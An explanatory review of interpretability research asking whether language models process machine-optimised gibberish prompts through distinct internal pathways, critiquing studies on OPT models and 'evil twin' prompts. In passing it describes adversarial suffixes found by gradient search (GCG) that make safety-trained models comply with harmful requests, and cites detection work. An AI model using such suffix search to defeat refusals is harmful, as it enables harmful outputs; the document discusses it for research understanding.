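# Do language models process machine-optimised prompts by distinct internal mechanisms?

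## How automated search finds prompts, and what a distinct mechanism would mean

A prompt is the text that a language model receives and then continues or answers. Most are natural prompts, which a person types in ordinary language. Since about 2019, researchers have also used programs to search for prompts. Such a program tries strings of tokens (the words, word fragments and symbols in a model's vocabulary), scores each by its effect on the model's output, and keeps the best one, called an optimised prompt. Many optimised prompts look like gibberish, but many of these work better than what a person would write.

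One machine-optimised prompt is `[X] Antarctica = sequelsStationrough [Y]`, where [X] is the name of a place, such as Lavoisier Island, and [Y] is the model's answer, the continent to which the place belongs. Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, tried it on OPT-1.3b, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, and it did better than the plain English "[X] belongs to the continent of [Y]". This is odd because the model learned by predicting human text, and hardly anyone has ever written "sequelsStationrough". Kervadec and colleagues then compared what happens inside the model with each kind of prompt and tentatively concluded that it had "fortuitously developed a distinct pathway to process unnatural language". Whether they are right depends on the experiments and on what counts as a distinct pathway.

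### Searching with gradients

The OPT string came out of AutoPrompt, a method that Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, built to find out what a model knows without training it any further. Take film reviews, where the task is to have the model label a review as positive or negative. A person might append "this movie was" and a blank, and check whether the model prefers "fantastic" or "terrible" for the blank. AutoPrompt appends a few free slots instead and fills them with whichever tokens make the right answer most probable over a batch of labelled reviews. Writing t for the tokens in the slots, the objective is

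maximise over t: the sum of log p(correct answer | review, t)

and there is nothing else in it.

Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, improves numbers in small steps, but tokens are discrete, and no program can move "dialogue" a small step towards "Clone". Inside the model, however, each token becomes a vector, its embedding, and the gradient at a slot gives the direction in which that vector would have to move to make the right answer more probable. AutoPrompt takes the dot product of this gradient with another token's embedding as a quick estimate of how much that token would help. It shortlists the tokens with the highest estimates, runs the model with each to measure its actual effect, keeps the best one, and repeats the process. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the method of *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), works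 in nearly the same way but considers swaps at every position, whereas AutoPrompt picks one position beforehand.

For film reviews, the best string for the model RoBERTa was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". With it, RoBERTa classified 91.4% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% with "this movie was". The gap was wider on factual questions, where the top answer from another model, BERT, was correct 43.3% of the time with optimised prompts and 31.1% with handwritten ones.

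The breakdown by type of fact makes this less puzzling. Handwritten prompts were competitive where the relation is easy to put into words, as with "was born in". The search did especially well where the wording is hard to get right. For an athlete's position, the handwritten prompt was "plays in" followed by a blank and "position", which could also be about an orchestra. The optimised prompt, "ediatric striker ice baseman defensive", is ungrammatical but clearly about sport.

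Shin and colleagues also did not allow proper nouns in the slots, or any token that was a correct answer in the training data, so that the search could not score well by putting common answers in the prompt. The Antarctica string would have failed that filter, and some of its success may come from pushing the model towards one frequent answer.

The slots of a continuous prompt don't have to hold tokens. *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (2021) treats that requirement as an artificial constraint and lets the search put any vector into a slot, which for BERT means 768 free numbers per slot. The search can again improve the prompt through small adjustments, and accuracy goes up, but nobody can type or read the result. One can look up the tokens nearest to each vector, and *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021) reports that these neighbours form tight clusters of related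 words, though the sequence as a whole remains hard to interpret. The neighbours are also a doubtful guide, because Kervadec and colleagues cite earlier work by Khashabi and others in which a continuous prompt could lie close to any text the researchers chose and still be just as effective.

### What the search is for

Automated prompt search originally aimed to improve task accuracy, but that aim has lost most of its practical interest because newer models follow plain instructions well. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) calls the goal of replacing handwritten prompts "somewhat obsolete".

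Search can also aim to imitate a natural prompt. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) searched for strings that make a model produce nearly the same outputs as the original. For "Name two ways to aerate soil." they got "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno".

Of the aims of automated search, defeating refusal has drawn the most attention. An attacker appends an optimised string, called an adversarial suffix, to a harmful request to make a safety-trained model comply.

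The search's objective matters when comparing mechanisms because it determines what else differs between the optimised prompt and the natural one. A prompt optimised for accuracy gives better answers than the natural prompt, so a difference in the model's internal activity may only reflect the difference between getting a fact right and getting it wrong. With an adversarial suffix, the model complies with a request it would otherwise refuse, so it would be very surprising if its internal activity were similar in both cases. A prompt optimised to imitate the natural prompt's effect keeps the output nearly constant, which makes this the cleanest comparison of the three.

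### Gibberish and machine origin are separate properties

The objective above scores only the model's output and has no term for grammar. OPT's vocabulary contains 50,265 tokens, so there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token prompts, and only a tiny fraction of them are readable English. The search will find readable text if it happens to score best, but there is no general reason why it should.

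Prompts mostly get worse when researchers also require them to be fluent. In *RLPrompt* (2022), prompts under a fluency constraint did much worse at rewriting text in another style. When Melamed and colleagues added a fluency penalty to their imitation search, the match to the original was worse on about 70 of 100 prompts. When they instead restricted the search to common English tokens, the match was about as good as before, which suggests that the stray foreign letters are unnecessary, even if the disorder is needed. Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, found a similar trade-off between interpretability and performance in GPT-2.

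*Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning* (2022) is a counter-example, because its fluency constraint made prompts both more readable and more accurate. In principle, a constraint cannot raise the best available score, since an unconstrained search could also find every fluent string. But it can help a search that gets stuck or overfits its training examples, and something like this probably happened here.

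Some optimised prompts are fluent, and some of these are attacks. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) assembled 1,012 adversarial prompts from five search methods, several of which aim for natural-looking text. They compared these with harmless prompts chosen to have similar perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. Perplexity over the whole prompt then separated the two groups about as well as chance. Because the prompts were deliberately matched, this result doesn't predict how well perplexity would work on ordinary traffic, but it shows that optimised text can be as predictable as harmless text. Text can also be gibberish without being optimised, as when someone types at random.

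Most comparisons set disordered optimised prompts against fluent human ones, so the prompts differ in both origin and fluency. The model receives only tokens, with no record of where they came from. If its activations differ, the cause may be odd text of any origin, or something particular to strings that a search has tuned to that model. Telling these apart requires comparing fluent optimised prompts with fluent human ones, or disordered optimised prompts with gibberish that no search selected.

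### The parts of a transformer

OPT is a transformer. So are the GPT, Gemini and Claude models, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) notes. A transformer turns each token into a vector and updates that vector layer by layer. Each layer adds two things to it, an attention output a and a feed-forward output f. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes the update, leaving out some details, as a plain sum:

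new h = old h + a + f

The running total h is the residual stream. Every position in the prompt has its own, and the model predicts the next token from the stream at the last position.

Attention carries information between positions. At the word "continent", an attention head (one of several that work in parallel in each layer) can use information from the stream at "Lavoisier". In models of this type, a head can draw only on the current position and earlier ones. The feed-forward block processes each position separately. Each of its many units computes a weighted sum of the incoming vector's entries and applies a non-linear function to get a single number, its activation. The unit then multiplies its own fixed vector by that activation and adds the result to the stream. Some researchers call these units knowledge neurons because earlier experiments linked individual units to particular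 concepts.

The residual stream is the only channel between components, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states in a formal proposition. A "pathway" can therefore be defined fairly concretely as a set of heads and units that write something into the stream, together with the later ones that read it and use it to produce an answer.

### Overlap and probes, ablation and patching

The simplest way to compare two prompts is by activation overlap, which is the number of units that both prompts activate divided by the number that at least one activates. If each prompt activates 100 units and they have 40 in common, the overlap is 40/160, or 25%. Even two English prompts for the same task don't overlap perfectly, so the overlap between a machine-optimised prompt and an English one means little unless it is compared with the overlap within each type.

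A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations, such as whether the prompt is natural or optimised. If it succeeds on prompts it was not trained on, the activations carry that information, but the model may not use it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that probing, at its height between 2016 and 2019, found many kinds of information in activations, and they warn that conclusions drawn from presence alone still need care. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) takes the stricter view that probes should serve only to generate hypotheses about causes. Activations also have so many dimensions that a probe can fit a chance pattern.

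Finding causes requires intervening in the network. In ablation, researchers remove a part of the network, typically by setting some activations to zero, and check whether the output changes. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the objection that zeroing can push the model into states that no real input would produce, so the damage may be due more to the strange state than to the missing part. Activation patching avoids this by copying in activations from a run on a different input.

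The direction of copying determines what the test shows. Suppose a model answers one prompt correctly but gets a corrupted version of it wrong. Copying an activation from the correct run into the incorrect one tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the right answer. Copying from the incorrect run into the correct one tests whether the original activation was necessary to keep it. A component can be necessary without being sufficient. In an example in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), three components are necessary but only one is sufficient by itself, because it is downstream of the other two.

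Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, place such methods on computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder. Probes are on the bottom rung, association, and overlap measures belong there too. Ablation and patching are one rung up, on intervention. Evidence from a lower rung does not support a claim on a higher one, and people tend to infer too much even from interventions. If editing a layer makes a model refuse, this shows that the edit changes refusal under the test conditions, but not that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will carry over to new attacks.

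The distinction between what a probe can decode and what affects a model's output matters in practice. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the parts of the image that showed the objects flipped the prediction, although probes could read little about the count from them. In the last layer, probes could read the count accurately from those parts, but patching them no longer affected the prediction.

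### Three things that "distinct mechanism" can mean

Joshi and colleagues also observe that the word "mechanism" refers to different quantities in different papers. For optimised prompts, saying that the mechanism is distinct can mean at least three things. The *activation claim* is that optimised and natural prompts produce measurably different activations. The *dependence claim* is that the model's output depends on different units for the two kinds of prompt. The *computation claim* is that the model gets from prompt to answer by a different procedure. Overlap measures and probes can establish the activation claim. Establishing the dependence claim requires ablation or patching, and establishing the computation claim requires more evidence than either of those methods provides by itself.

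The activation claim can hold without the dependence claim. Suppose a model with two units is asked a question about Lavoisier Island. Unit A responds to stray symbols such as "=", and unit B responds to the names of Antarctic places. The score for the answer "Antarctica" is 3 × B + 0 × A, so a stray symbol in the prompt activates unit A, but unit A has no influence on the score.

| Run | Unit A | Unit B | Score for "Antarctica" |
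|---|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Optimised prompt | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Optimised prompt, A set to zero | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Optimised prompt, B set to zero | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| English prompt, B set to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The activation overlap between the two prompts is only one half, and a probe that reads unit A can tell them apart without error. Yet switching off A changes neither answer, while switching off B ruins both equally. Unit A responds to the "=", but the model produces its answer in the same way for both prompts.

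Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) found something similar in real models. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, they trained probes that separated optimised from natural prompts with high accuracy. They then zeroed the features that differed most between the two types, and in most layers this disturbed the output about equally for both. Unlike unit A, those features did affect the output, but they generally mattered no more for optimised prompts than for natural ones.

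The dependence claim can be true even if the computation claim is false. Suppose the invented model had a second copy of unit B, and the original responded only after English text while the copy responded only after an "=". Each prompt would then depend on a different unit, and ablation would show this. But both units would do the same job of recognising an Antarctic place name, so it would be misleading to describe these two pathways as two ways of processing language.

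For the computation claim to be true, the optimised prompt would have to work by other means, for example by raising the score for "Antarctica" whatever place the question is about. The two prompts would then give the same answers for a list of Antarctic islands but different answers for Madagascar.

Matching outputs therefore cannot show whether two mechanisms are the same. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes two small networks, one with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs at a chosen delay have exactly the same probability distribution. No number of input-output trials at that delay can tell them apart, but recording a single internal unit distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

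That is encouraging for anyone who wants to look inside a model, but the two candidate networks were known in advance, and a recording only had to distinguish between them. Nobody has such a list of candidates for how OPT-1.3b names continents. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) provides some theoretical help. It separates a network's circuits, its representations and the interpretation of what it does as three levels of description, and offers a proof that similarity between representations can describe when two interpretations are equivalent. But someone has to propose an interpretation first, and for gibberish prompts that is the hard part. Kervadec and colleagues say they do not know how the units that respond to punctuation and special characters help the model reach the right continent.

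## Fact-retrieval prompts in two OPT models

The claim that language models process unnatural input along a separate pathway comes from a conference paper of December 2023. Kervadec and colleagues, a group at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona, studied OPT-1.3b and the smaller OPT-350m. Both models were small even then, and they only continue text, without the further training that teaches a chat model to follow instructions. The researchers warn that such training might significantly affect how a model responds to gibberish. Their numbers can't be assumed to hold for current models.

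### Three types of prompt for the same facts

The facts came from LAMA, a dataset that stores each fact as a relation, a subject and an object, such as "continent of", "Lavoisier Island" and "Antarctica". The authors used a subset with 41 relations and up to 1,000 facts for each, and treated each relation as a separate task. They chose fact retrieval because the prompt has to include some content. A translation prompt may only need to indicate the task, but a prompt for retrieving continents needs something geographical in it.

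Each relation had human, discrete and continuous prompts. The human prompts were paraphrases of the relation, mostly from a collection that experts had checked. The discrete prompts came from AutoPrompt and were five tokens long, the average length of the human prompts. The continuous prompts were five slots long and came from OptiPrompt, the method of *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*. Each method ran ten times per relation with different random seeds, to allow comparisons between optimised prompts as well.

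They then kept a relation only if every prompt type had at least one prompt with more than 10% accuracy, which left 21 relations for OPT-350m and 24 for OPT-1.3b. Each relation had on average about six human prompts, eight or nine discrete ones and nine or ten continuous ones. There is little point in studying how a model processes a prompt it cannot use, but this filter removed more than 40% of the relations, and the results cover only facts that these models could sometimes produce when asked in plain English.

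### Better answers from stranger prompts

| Model and measure | Human | Discrete | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350m: accuracy | 29.5% | 43.4% | 54.9% |
| OPT-350m: prompt perplexity | 600 | 40,900 | – |
| OPT-350m: output entropy | 5.0 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| OPT-350m: attention spread | 34.4% | 30.0% | 23.2% |
| OPT-1.3b: accuracy | 28.8% | 46.1% | 58.0% |
| OPT-1.3b: prompt perplexity | 400 | 30,300 | – |
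| OPT-1.3b: output entropy | 4.7 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| OPT-1.3b: attention spread | 30.8% | 28.7% | 29.4% |

Accuracy is the share of facts for which the model's most probable next token was the right answer. Optimised prompts were much more accurate than human-written ones, and the continuous prompts were roughly twice as accurate.

The perplexities are remarkable. A model with no expectations at all, for which each of the 50,265 tokens in OPT's vocabulary was equally likely, would have a perplexity of 50,265. The discrete prompts came fairly close to that, so OPT could hardly have been more surprised by them, and it still answered better. Among handwritten prompts, earlier work by Gonen and others had found the opposite pattern, with less surprising prompts giving better results. (Perplexity has no obvious meaning for continuous prompts, because their vectors are not tokens that a model could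 have predicted.)

Output entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and is zero if the model puts all of it on one token. Optimised prompts gave higher accuracy and lower entropy. The paper took the lower entropy as a sign of better calibration, meaning that the model is more confident when it is right, though a footnote acknowledges that entropy doesn't test this directly. The search also indirectly favours low entropy, since it selects prompts that concentrate probability on the correct answer.

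Attention spread is the share of attention values, counted from the largest down, needed to reach 90% of the total. A low value means a head concentrates on a few tokens. The difference between human and continuous prompts looks solid in OPT-350m, where the middle 95% of human prompts ranged from 29.2% to 39.7% and the middle 95% of continuous prompts from 21.1% to 25.5%.

In OPT-1.3b, however, the same ranges were 17.0% to 85.8% for human prompts, 16.6% to 84.4% for discrete ones and 14.3% to 74.7% for continuous ones. Kervadec and colleagues call these ranges confidence intervals, but they describe how much individual prompts vary, so a small difference between the averages could still be real. But the gap of about two points is tiny compared with that variation, and the continuous prompts did not have the most concentrated attention in this model. The attention result is therefore only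 very weakly supported in OPT-1.3b, though the evidence for it in the other model is good.

### Counting the units that two prompts share

The main evidence for separate pathways is activation overlap in the feed-forward layers. Each prompt is a template that the authors fill with many subjects. According to their appendix, a unit counts as active for a template if its activation is above zero for more than 20% of the subjects. They then computed the overlap between pairs of templates for the same relation.

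Suppose a model has six units, and three templates each ask about the same ten islands. A unit then counts as active if its activation is positive for at least three islands. The table shows the number of islands for which each unit's activation is positive, with active units in bold.

| Unit | English template A | English template B | Optimised template |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **10** | **9** | **8** |
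| 2 | **7** | **6** | 1 |
| 3 | **5** | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | **4** | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | **9** |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | **3** |

The English templates share units 1 and 2 out of the four that either activates, so their overlap is 2/4, or 50%. Template A and the optimised prompt share only unit 1 out of five, so their overlap is 1/5, or 20%. Template B and the optimised prompt also overlap by 20%. Every unit with a response above zero counts equally, regardless of how strong the response is or how much it affects the answer.

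The averages in the real models were similar. Overlap between prompts of the same type ranged from 33% to 66%, and overlap between prompts of different types from 13% to 26%. The contrast was greatest between human and continuous prompts.

These figures establish that the three types of prompt produce different activations. It is less clear whether they show a special pathway for unnatural language, because discrete and continuous prompts, which are both optimised and unnatural, also shared few units with each other. If the models had one pathway for unnatural input, these two types should have overlapped a good deal. The figures fit better with each of the three types producing its own pattern of activation.

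Overlap also depends on how many units each prompt activates. If an English prompt activates 100 units and an optimised one activates the same 100 plus 200 more, the overlap is only 33%. This may have lowered the measured overlap, because optimised prompts of both types had more highly active units than human prompts in the first layer and, to a lesser extent, in the last.

A smaller worry is that some of the average overlaps may be too high. The pseudo-code in the appendix goes through all pairs of templates for a relation, including each template paired with itself, which gives an overlap of 100%. With nine templates, one pair in nine would be a template paired with itself, and a true average of 25% would come out as 33%. These pairs may well have been removed before averaging. If they were not, the gap between the two ranges is narrower than it looks.

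### Classifiers tested on unseen relations

As a second check, Kervadec and colleagues trained probes to identify a prompt's type from the activations in a single layer. They trained each probe on 16 or 18 relations and tested it on five or six others, so it could not succeed by picking up on, say, geographical vocabulary. They repeated this for four splits of the relations, with five random seeds each, and balanced the prompt types in each test set so that guessing would give 50% accuracy.

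The probes did far better than guessing in all 24 layers of both models, and their accuracy was typically very high. The training method pushed weights towards zero, leaving only about one in 200 nonzero on average. So every layer has a small set of units that reliably separates the prompt types, even on facts the probe has never encountered. This is the study's best evidence for the activation claim, stronger than the overlap figures, because the probes' accuracy cannot come from the content of particular relations.

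The probes generally separated discrete prompts from continuous ones more easily than from human ones. By this measure too, discrete prompts, which consist of real tokens, were closer to human prompts than to continuous ones, even though both discrete and continuous prompts are optimised. A simple division into natural and unnatural prompts does not predict this.

Kervadec and colleagues included no shuffled English prompts and no strings of random tokens. Their probes may therefore only be detecting disorder. (Melamed and colleagues did include randomly generated prompts as a baseline when they trained probes on prompts with matched outputs.)

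### When overlap stops predicting the answer

The paper's most interesting results are the correlations between activation overlap and output agreement across pairs of prompts for the same relation. Output agreement is the share of test facts on which both prompts led to the same answer. A positive correlation would mean that pairs with more overlap also tend to agree more often.

Two prompts of the same type tend to give the same answer more often when they share more units, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.66. For prompts of different types, such as a human prompt and a discrete prompt, the correlation is near zero, from −0.04 to 0.13.

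One explanation is that the model has separate routes to the same answer, so you can't predict a prompt's answer from the number of shared units. Kervadec and colleagues interpret it roughly this way, writing that it is hard to predict which pathway the model will use without knowing the type of input.

Most of the units counted in the overlap may also have little to do with the answer. Correlations within a type could then still be high because of the wording. English prompts with similar words activate similar units (input similarity and overlap correlate at 0.73 for human prompts in OPT-350m and 0.65 in OPT-1.3b), and they also tend to get the same answers (0.53 and 0.58). Overlap and agreement would correlate because both follow from similar wording, even if the shared units did not produce the shared answers. Inputs of different types are much less similar, so this common cause mostly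 disappears. If overlap across types also varies little from pair to pair, its correlation with any other variable will be low for statistical reasons alone.

The correlations cannot distinguish between these explanations. Measuring overlap only on facts for which two prompts give the same answer would help, but the authors averaged it over all facts. In OPT-1.3b, the discrete prompts were right 46% of the time and the human ones 29%, so a discrete prompt and a human prompt must, on average, have led to different answers on at least 17% of facts. The overlap measurements therefore cannot support the abstract's description of internal differences arising "even when producing a similar output".

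### From typical units to a linguistic circuit

After finding that the prompt types activate different units, Kervadec and colleagues tried to find out what those units respond to. They counted a unit as typical of one type if it was among the 20% most often active for that type and among the 20% least often active for both of the others. The unit also had to matter for the output, so they kept only those in the top quarter by the gradient of the top answer's probability, which estimates how much that probability would change if the unit's activation changed slightly. Very few units passed for discrete or human prompts.

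| Typical units | Human | Discrete | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350m | 14 | 4 | 58 |
| OPT-1.3b | 6 | 4 | 238 |

To characterise a unit, they ran Wikipedia text through the model and noted its average activation for every item in the vocabulary. They kept the 500 items that activated it most. Then they scored how distinctive each item v was for a prompt type t with a formula from corpus linguistics called local mutual information:

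LMI = n × log [ P(v, t) / ( P(v) × P(t) ) ]

Here n is the number of times the item appears in the lists for that type's units. The fraction compares how often the item and the type co-occur to how often they would by chance. An item scores highly if it appears in many of the lists for one type and few of the lists for other types.

In OPT-350m, the top items for human prompts were nearly all real words, such as "why", "does", "noticed" and "really". Those for discrete prompts included programming terms such as "iterator" and "filename", along with some ordinary words and word fragments. Those for continuous prompts were punctuation, code fragments and non-Latin characters. Based on this, the authors suggested in their abstract that "only natural language prompts recruit a genuinely linguistic circuit".

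Results were similar when they loosened the thresholds to let in more units, and when they based the lists on the tokens the model was about to predict instead of those it was reading, although the items for optimised prompts then looked somewhat more like language. The human and discrete units also sat well beyond the first layer, which is where one would expect units that merely detect odd characters. So the pattern is probably at least partly real, but it does not justify the word "only" in the abstract, or the word "circuit".

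The selection rule does not justify the word "only", because a unit must rarely be activated by optimised prompts to count as typical of human ones. Suppose OPT has a thousand units for grammar and word meaning, and both kinds of prompt use all of them. None would count as typical of either kind, so the analysis would leave them all out. The overlap between types was low but never zero, and the analysis did not cover what the shared units respond to. The few units used by optimised prompts but not by English tend to respond to strange material. That is compatible with optimised prompts also using many linguistic units.

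The profile for discrete prompts also rests on only four units in each model, and the profile for human prompts in OPT-1.3b on only six. Four units yield four lists of 500 items, so one unusual unit can have a large effect on the top 30. In OPT-350m, for example, the items that most strongly activate unit 674 in layer 10 include "magikarp", "debian", "minecraft" and "bitcoin". The paper describes the method as noisy and sensitive to rare tokens like these.

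The study did not identify a circuit, which would require tracing connections between units that together produce an answer. It also did not ablate any unit to see whether this harmed the answers to English prompts more than the others. The gradient filter partly supports the dependence claim, since it picks units for which a small change would affect the output. But it only covers small changes, and a quarter of all units pass it by definition.

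The interpretation of individual units is also shaky, because it relies on the idea of knowledge neurons. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calls this idea an oversimplification that does not adequately explain how models express facts. If that is right, overlap still measures something, but a list of words that activate a unit is weaker evidence of what the unit contributes to an answer.

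For discrete prompts, the contrast with English was also weaker in the larger model. Overlap between prompt types tended to be higher in OPT-1.3b, and the top items for discrete prompts included words like "early", "complex", "monitor" and "crazy". The words still missing were mostly function words and inflected verbs. The paper mentions that processing may converge as models grow. Two sizes of one model family are far too few to establish a trend, but if there is one, it counts against extending the claim to modern models, which are much larger.

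### Is it more than a happy accident?

Kervadec and colleagues think that lucky connections for single tasks cannot fully explain why optimised prompts work. On that view, which they discuss as a "happy accident", the prompts need no special pathway. A trained network has so many connections that some odd string will happen to push it towards the right answers for one task, and a search that tries enough strings will find it. Kervadec and colleagues do agree that the special pathways must have arisen as an unforeseen side effect of training, since OPT can hardly have come across anything like these prompts.

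One of their reasons is that some of the same units are active across many relations. The probes' success on unseen relations also suggests this. The overlap is reasonable evidence that the pattern is not purely an accident of particular tasks. However, the same overlap would appear if those units simply respond to stray symbols, which optimised prompts for every relation contain.

They also point to the low output entropy, arguing that accidental connections should not make a model so confident. This is less convincing because the search optimises prompts for the probability of the right answer, so it would favour accidental connections that produce confident outputs.

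Rakotonirina and others showed that some discrete prompts found on one model also work on another, which is hard to explain if each search exploits the quirks of a single network. The OPT study suggests that transformers trained on similar web text may develop similar unnatural pathways. But a prompt may also transfer because it contains a useful word, as the Antarctica string does.

Finally, they tested whether the network needs training at all. They ran both searches, with the same settings as before, on three versions of OPT-1.3b with random weights. Discrete prompts scored 0% in nearly every case. Continuous prompts could at best make the network give the most common answer for a relation every time.

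This control is useful for testing whether the search retrieves facts from the model or writes them into the prompt, which is a narrower question than the one about pathways. A continuous prompt for OPT-1.3b has five vectors of 2,048 numbers each, so the search has more than 10,000 numbers in which to store information about the training facts. Yet on random networks, it produced only one constant answer. The optimised prompts must therefore depend on something that the model learned in training.

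But the sceptic can accept this, because a random network has never learned where Lavoisier Island is, so no prompt could retrieve it, even one in plain English. The control therefore cannot show whether a trained model processes gibberish through a separate pathway or the same one it uses for English. The group later leaned towards a shared pathway. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, after removing and replacing tokens, they concluded that such prompts "emerge naturally from the way LMs process linguistic inputs in general".

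### Language-selective units in 18 models

Later work makes it more plausible that models have something like a linguistic circuit, whether or not optimised prompts bypass it. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) borrowed a test that neuroscientists use to find the language areas of the human brain. They gave 18 models 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 strings of twelve non-words, such as "ot momp vo detlerence". They then compared each unit's activations on the two sets and defined a model's language units as those with the largest difference in favour of sentences.

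They then ablated these units in ten of the models and tested grammar and general language understanding on three benchmarks. Ablating the top 1% of language units lowered the average score from 73.3 to 44.8, while ablating the same number of randomly chosen units lowered it only to 70.9. Ablating just 0.125% of the language units lowered it to 61.0. When asked to continue "The quick brown fox", LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct produced "of An O of An O of" without its language units, but still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" without the random ones.

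This is much stronger evidence than the word lists for OPT. AlKhamissi and colleagues studied hundreds or thousands of units per model, compared with Kervadec and colleagues' 14 and 6 in the two OPT models, and they showed by intervention that the units matter. However, their units are entries of the vector that a whole transformer layer outputs, whereas Kervadec and colleagues measured units inside the feed-forward block. AlKhamissi and colleagues' 18 models also did not include OPT.

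More importantly, the EPFL study did not test optimised prompts. Besides sentences and non-words, its materials included scrambled sentences, sentences with invented content words, arithmetic, C++ code and random characters. The language units responded most to proper sentences, and the overall pattern resembled that in the brain, which responds less to scrambled sentences and sentences with invented words, and least to strings of non-words. A discrete prompt usually mixes real words with fragments and symbols, so it might activate the language units less than a sentence but more than noise. If so, natural prompts would not be the only ones to activate them.

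Neither group tried the obvious experiment, which is to ablate the language units and then ask for the same facts with English and optimised prompts. If optimised prompts avoid the linguistic circuit, the ablated model should lose its answers to the English prompts but keep most of its answers to the optimised ones.

It would take some care, because a model that can no longer produce any sensible token will fail with every prompt. AlKhamissi and colleagues write that ablating the language units leaves a model unable to do any task that someone presents in words. In EPFL's *A step towards understanding machine intelligence the human way* (2025), a news item about the study, co-author Martin Schrimpf says that the model "could probably still work well on everything else", but adds that the team did not test this. (The item also puts the crucial units at fewer than 100, or about 1%. In the models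 that the team ablated, 1% was between 368 and 2,048 units.)

A smaller ablation might avoid the problem. In LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, removing the top 0.25% of language units (327 units) lowered the average benchmark score only from 77.1 to 72.2. A model with so few units removed can still answer questions, so the test could reveal a difference between English and optimised prompts.

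## Prompts with matched outputs in 17 models

The OPT experiments could not rule out that differences in the answers caused the differences in activity. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, a November 2025 conference paper by Melamed and colleagues, reduced this problem by comparing each natural prompt with its "evil twin", a string optimised to produce nearly the same output.

The researchers used 17 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Pythia, Qwen and SmolLM families, with between 135 million and 3 billion parameters. Nine were base models, which like OPT only continue text, and the other eight were instruction-tuned for chat. The researchers also trained a small model, word-stories, on synthetic stories that a three-year-old should be able to follow. Its vocabulary is made up of whole words, so its evil twins contain no word fragments. The twin of "Tom was nice and they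 played together in the grass." begins "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles Wee Table Bananas", which is gibberish made of recognisable words.

### How close is the match?

The search objective comes from *Prompts have evil twins*, where Melamed and colleagues treat a prompt as a probability distribution over everything the model might write next. Two prompts are functionally similar if their distributions are similar, and the measure of this is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

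KL(p* ‖ p) = average over d of [ log P(d | p*) − log P(d | p) ]

Here p* is the natural prompt, p is the candidate twin, and d is a continuation the model generates after p*. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

The researchers can't average over all possible continuations, so they sample some (100 per prompt in the earlier paper). Suppose they sampled only three, with log-probabilities of −20, −22 and −24 after the natural prompt and −24, −27 and −27 after the twin. The differences are 4, 5 and 3, so the estimated divergence is their average, 4. The log-probabilities after the natural prompt don't depend on the twin, so minimising the divergence means finding the twin that makes the sampled continuations most probable, which GCG can do.

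In the 17-model study, the search ran for up to 500 steps and stopped early once the divergence was 5 or less. Melamed and colleagues then discarded every twin with a divergence above 10. A divergence of 5 means that the natural prompt's continuations are typically about 150 times less probable after the twin than after the natural prompt. That factor applies to a whole continuation, so over 100 tokens, each token is on average only about 5% less probable.

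English rewordings can have higher divergences. In *Prompts have evil twins*, GPT-4 was shown the sampled continuations and asked for a prompt that could have produced them. For "Describe the star formation process.", it suggested "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a divergence of 16.3, compared with 4.4 for the evil twin. In the paper's first five examples, GPT-4's suggestions range from 12.9 to 19.4 and the twins from 1.6 to 4.4. These figures are for one model, Vicuna-7b, so they are only a rough guide to what a divergence of 5 or 10 means in other models.

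However, the thresholds guarantee very little. The researchers justify using KL divergence partly on the grounds that it limits the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two prompts give to the same set of outputs. The limit is the square root of half the divergence. At a divergence of 5, it is about 1.6, which excludes nothing because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

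A twin can also have a low divergence even if it sometimes goes wrong. A twin that behaved exactly like the natural prompt half the time and produced unrelated text the other half would have a divergence of only log 2, or about 0.7. In the worst case, a twin with a divergence of 5 would behave like the natural prompt less than 1% of the time.

Real twins are much better than that. GPT-4 graded Vicuna-7b's responses to 100 twins found on that model and judged that 71 answered the natural prompt faithfully, 22 answered it to some extent and 7 did not answer it at all. Those searches started from GPT-4's suggestions, which gave them an advantage. "Matched outputs" describes the typical pair fairly, but some pairs surely differ in ways that would show up in the activations, especially in the last layers.

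The filter also limits the results to natural prompts for which the search found an adequate twin. The researchers optimised 1,200 prompts for each open model and kept between 532 (base Qwen2.5-1.5b) and 1,156 (base Gemma-2-2b), about three quarters overall. For word-stories they kept 2,043 of 5,000.

Nor does matching the outputs remove the difference in fluency, so any internal difference could still come from the twins' disorder.

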